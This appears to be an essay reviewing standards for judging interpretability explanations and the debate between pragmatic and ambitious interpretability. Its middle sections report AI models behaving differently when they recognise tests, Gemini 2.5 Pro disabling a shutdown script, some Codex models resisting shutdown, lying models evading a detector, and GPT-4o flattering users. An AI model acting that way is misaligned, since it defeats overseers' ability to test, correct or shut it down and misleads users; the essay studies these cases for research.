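A record of every multiplication and addition in one run identifies the causes of its output, but it is as long as the calculation itself. A short explanation may still mean nothing to its reader. For example, `sum(x)%2` describes a parity network exactly in eight characters, but it doesn't help someone who has never programmed.

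| Standard | What passing it shows | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The explanation helps its reader predict outputs | How the network produces them | Experiments on people, or reliance on a model as the judge |
| Intervention | The changes that researchers tried had the implied effects | Rival explanations that pass the same tests | Many runs, and the choice of an alignment map |
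| Short description | The explanation exploits a regularity | Whether anyone can understand it | A long search, and the choice of a code |
| Proof or estimate | A guarantee, or an estimate at least as good as sampling | Why a particular output occurred | Years of work, so far only on small or random networks |

If two explanations pass different tests, we need a way to weigh the tests against each other or a reason to care more about one of them.

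### A list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to weigh the standards using a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw the list from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science.

The first account is Bayesian, which means that it judges an explanation by the probabilities it gives to what we observe. *Accuracy* is the probability of the actual observations if the explanation is true. *Precision* measures how much the explanation rules out, so "the output is 0 or 1" is true but imprecise. The *prior* is how probable the explanation was before anyone looked at the data. *Co-explanation* measures how well an explanation connects several observations:

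co-explanation = log₂ (probability of all the observations together / product of their separate probabilities)

Suppose we know only that a network computes either XOR or its opposite, with equal probability. Each of its four outputs then has a probability of 1/2, and the product of these is 1/16. But the probability of all four together is 1/2, because any one output determines the other three. This is 8 times the product, so the co-explanation is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

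Oddly, this formula gives the explanation "the output is 1 when the inputs differ" a co-explanation of 0, the same as a lookup table, because both assign every correct output a probability of 1. Covering many cases with one idea doesn't raise co-explanation if the explanation already makes each case certain.

From the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take consistency, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, which is success on data that nobody used to build the explanation. From Karl Popper they take the requirement that an explanation be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score,

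log(accuracy) − complexity,

and call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise it. The fourth account, from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, favours explanations that appeal to general laws. "All gases expand when heated at constant pressure" is a law, whereas "every member of this school board is bald" may be true only by coincidence.

The score for being hard to vary is less demanding than it sounds. The 1,024-bit table of ten-bit parity passes, because deleting an entry reduces complexity by one bit but leaves one output to be guessed at random, which reduces accuracy by one bit. The 48-bit rule scores far better, but small edits to the table can't produce it. We need to count simplicity as a separate virtue to prefer the rule.

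Ayonrinde and Jaburi require every mechanistic explanation to be causal and falsifiable. Among explanations that meet both requirements, the virtues they consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A full record of the network's calculations is causal, falsifiable and perfectly accurate, but it has none of these three virtues.

They then rate four methods. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats each one as a typical member of its group. The explanation is easy to test, and using fewer groups makes it simpler, but it doesn't identify causes. The features of a sparse autoencoder can form part of a causal explanation, but some hardly affect the model's output, so researchers could change them freely without making the explanation any worse at predicting that output. Circuits trace causes, but researchers usually explain them one at a time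 and have few general laws about which circuits to expect.

Compact proofs do best among the standards, though even they do only moderately well on general laws. They are strictly a way of evaluating explanations that researchers have found by other means. A more accurate explanation allows a tighter guarantee, and a simpler one allows a shorter proof, but a guarantee is usually worthless without a causal account to support it.

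### When virtues conflict

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues such as accuracy and simplicity can conflict, but their list of virtues can still eliminate some explanations. Suppose one rule for a parity network takes 48 bits and is wrong on three inputs, while another takes 60 bits and is wrong on five. If they are otherwise equal, there is no reason to choose the second. But a 20-bit rule that is wrong on seven inputs is simpler than the first and less accurate, and the list includes no method for weighing the bits saved against the extra errors.

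Compact proofs measure both qualities, but someone still has to decide whether a stronger guarantee is worth the extra computation.

Kuhn thought that scientists could share a list of virtues and still reasonably disagree. For example, an Earth-centred astronomy fitted the physics of Copernicus's time better, while Copernicus's system gave a simpler account of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that researchers with different goals can give the virtues different weights. So the list narrows the choice, but researchers have to choose among the remaining options based on what the explanation is for.

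It is also uncertain whether simpler explanations of neural networks are more likely to be true. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, a simple explanation may be useful because it leaves out much of what the network does.

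### The pragmatic turn

In that post, the team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its projects now usually start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, such as models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers then choose a *proxy task*, a related problem on which they can measure progress with current models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

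One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. For the first half of that year, it mainly tried to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active features. The error fell, but nobody knew what a slightly lower error made possible. The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

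In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that across these results, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses that researchers would not have thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. The team points out that this simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders, and that the researchers understood the model only very incompletely.

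In another case, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This result supports confusion as the explanation, but a model with a weak tendency to avoid shutdown might also obey a firmer instruction. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

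The team also thinks complete reverse-engineering remains far off. Larger dictionaries still leave substantial errors, and other parts of a network can take over when researchers remove one, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. Meanwhile, models have begun to show behaviour that safety researchers could previously only imagine. The team says researchers should also have to show that ambitious work helps with tasks, though it doesn't claim that such work is useless.

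### Whether usefulness is understanding

A method can succeed at a task without showing how the model works. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations changed its behaviour, but this alone doesn't show that the direction represents being in a test. The direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it explains the result. Researchers would need to know more about what the direction does to rule it out, so even this practical conclusion depends partly on understanding how the model works.

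*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, warns that the more people optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the original goal. The team's own example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that lies without writing this down. The team therefore recommends checking proxy tasks regularly and replacing them when they stop tracking the goal.

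A partly false explanation can also be useful. For example, a description from a natural language autoencoder could include invented details and still help an auditor find a model's hidden goal.

However, a proxy task can test understanding. In one that Google DeepMind praises, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to find it. But some of the successful methods amounted to searching the training data for suspicious documents. An explanation that fails to beat a simple method at a task may still be true, because the simple method may already provide everything the task requires.

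Other critics worry that researchers will stop pursuing work whose uses they can't foresee. One reader objected in a comment on the post that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compares pragmatic interpretability with spectacle-making in Venice around 1600. Galileo used the same glass to build telescopes, which had an obvious military use, and then studied the sky with one, which had no such use. After another reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the major scientific questions of his time, Bau revised the essay to include those questions. The revised story supports curiosity guided by good questions, which is closer to what the team recommends.

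The team agrees that some people should do such research, but thinks the field already has too much of it because researchers enjoy doing it. The team advises researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that could confirm what they found. It's hard to judge this advice from successful cases alone, because we rarely hear about explorations that led nowhere or discoveries that people gave up on too early.

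### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by an OpenAI researcher, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. It compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the whole program as it runs. A debugger can reveal mistaken assumptions that the programmer didn't know they were making. The post also argues that future AI may be very different from current models, and that if we don't know why a safety method works, we won't know when it will stop working.

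Ambitious interpretability work arguably does have a source of feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with values simulated from an explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. Every current method scores zero on the strongest such tests, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

The author cites work on training sparse models, which have few connections, as evidence of progress. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John included 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and units explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity. These circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test, which used averages over all kinds of text as the replacement values. But the researchers trained new models to be readable instead of explaining existing ones, and the author accepts that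 this method can't itself scale to the largest models.

A commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because large models contain far more detail than any person could hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter also asked how seeking full understanding differs from the pragmatic approach if the goal is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods can. The author's best reply is that the two approaches lead to different choices about what to study. Pragmatists consider a tiny language model too artificial for most purposes, while the author expects us to learn how to explain the next model by fully explaining a tiny one.

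*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for deeper theory. It compares neural networks with steam engines, which people built before anyone had a theory of heat. The theory that followed explained much more than engines. The steam engine example shows that fundamental theory can be useful even after engineers have succeeded without it, but it doesn't indicate how long a theory of deep learning will take.

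### Aims that need no explanation

A more radical response is that many people who ask for interpretability want something else. The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes this argument in a paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*. She holds that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is usually a means to a further end, such as avoiding discrimination or having good reason to trust a result. In her view, people who treat it as the only means overlook other solutions.

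A bank that wants to know whether its network treats two groups of applicants unequally can compare the network's decisions and errors for the two groups. A doctor who wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis may learn more from a well-run trial than from a list of weights. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it could prevent a model from working in new settings or doctors from making good decisions with it. He also examines alternatives to explanation, including *reliabilism*, the view that we can justifiably rely on a reliable process even if we don't know how it works.

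Krishnan's argument is strongest when we know what we are worried about and can test for it. But researchers discovered the pneumonia model's problem with asthma by reading the rules that another model had learned from the same records. Until then, nobody had a reason to test for it. Direct tests also fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, as Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done. Krishnan's advice to state what we want an explanation for is still useful in these cases, because the standard it has to meet depends on that purpose.

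### Matching the standard to the purpose

Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network into parts may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. The best standard for interpretability may also depend on which of these goals researchers have.

We should use the prediction standard when we want to predict a network's ordinary behaviour, and test explanations on the kinds of input the network will receive in use. The causes of the behaviour matter less for this purpose, so a lookup table or an imitation of the network may be enough as long as conditions stay the same. If we need only a few answers, it is easier to run the network itself.

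To find a fault, researchers first need good hypotheses, and even an unreliable description can supply one. They should then test it by intervention, because a repair is itself an intervention. Before editing a circuit, an engineer also needs to know how the edit will affect other behaviour. But many repairs don't require anyone to look inside the network. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and its instructions.

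Ruling out rare failures requires a proof or a reliable estimate. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses. It has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a failure, but if people use it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. An explanation that is right on 99.9% of inputs may be wrong about all of these failures. A deliberate search finds failures faster than random tests do, but finding none doesn't give us an upper limit on how often they occur.

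Nobody can yet provide such proofs or estimates for large language models, so anyone assessing one now must use weaker evidence. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on the assessment, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise. This division of effort seems sensible, provided nobody presents the test results as a guarantee.

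Scientific knowledge requires short explanations that apply to many networks and remain accurate under interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that researchers who only catalogue a model's features resemble a biologist who names every beetle without studying how beetles evolved. Simon and colleagues want a theory of how networks learn, comparable to the mechanics of moving objects. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, but someone trying to rule out rare failures needs those guarantees. They also want to specify where the theory stops working.

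People may also want to learn something new about the world from a network. Bau thinks that expanding human knowledge is the most important purpose of interpretability and that researchers neglect it. The right test for this purpose is whether an explanation helps people do something they couldn't do before. He recommends a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, in which chess grandmasters got better at solving certain positions after studying ideas the researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.
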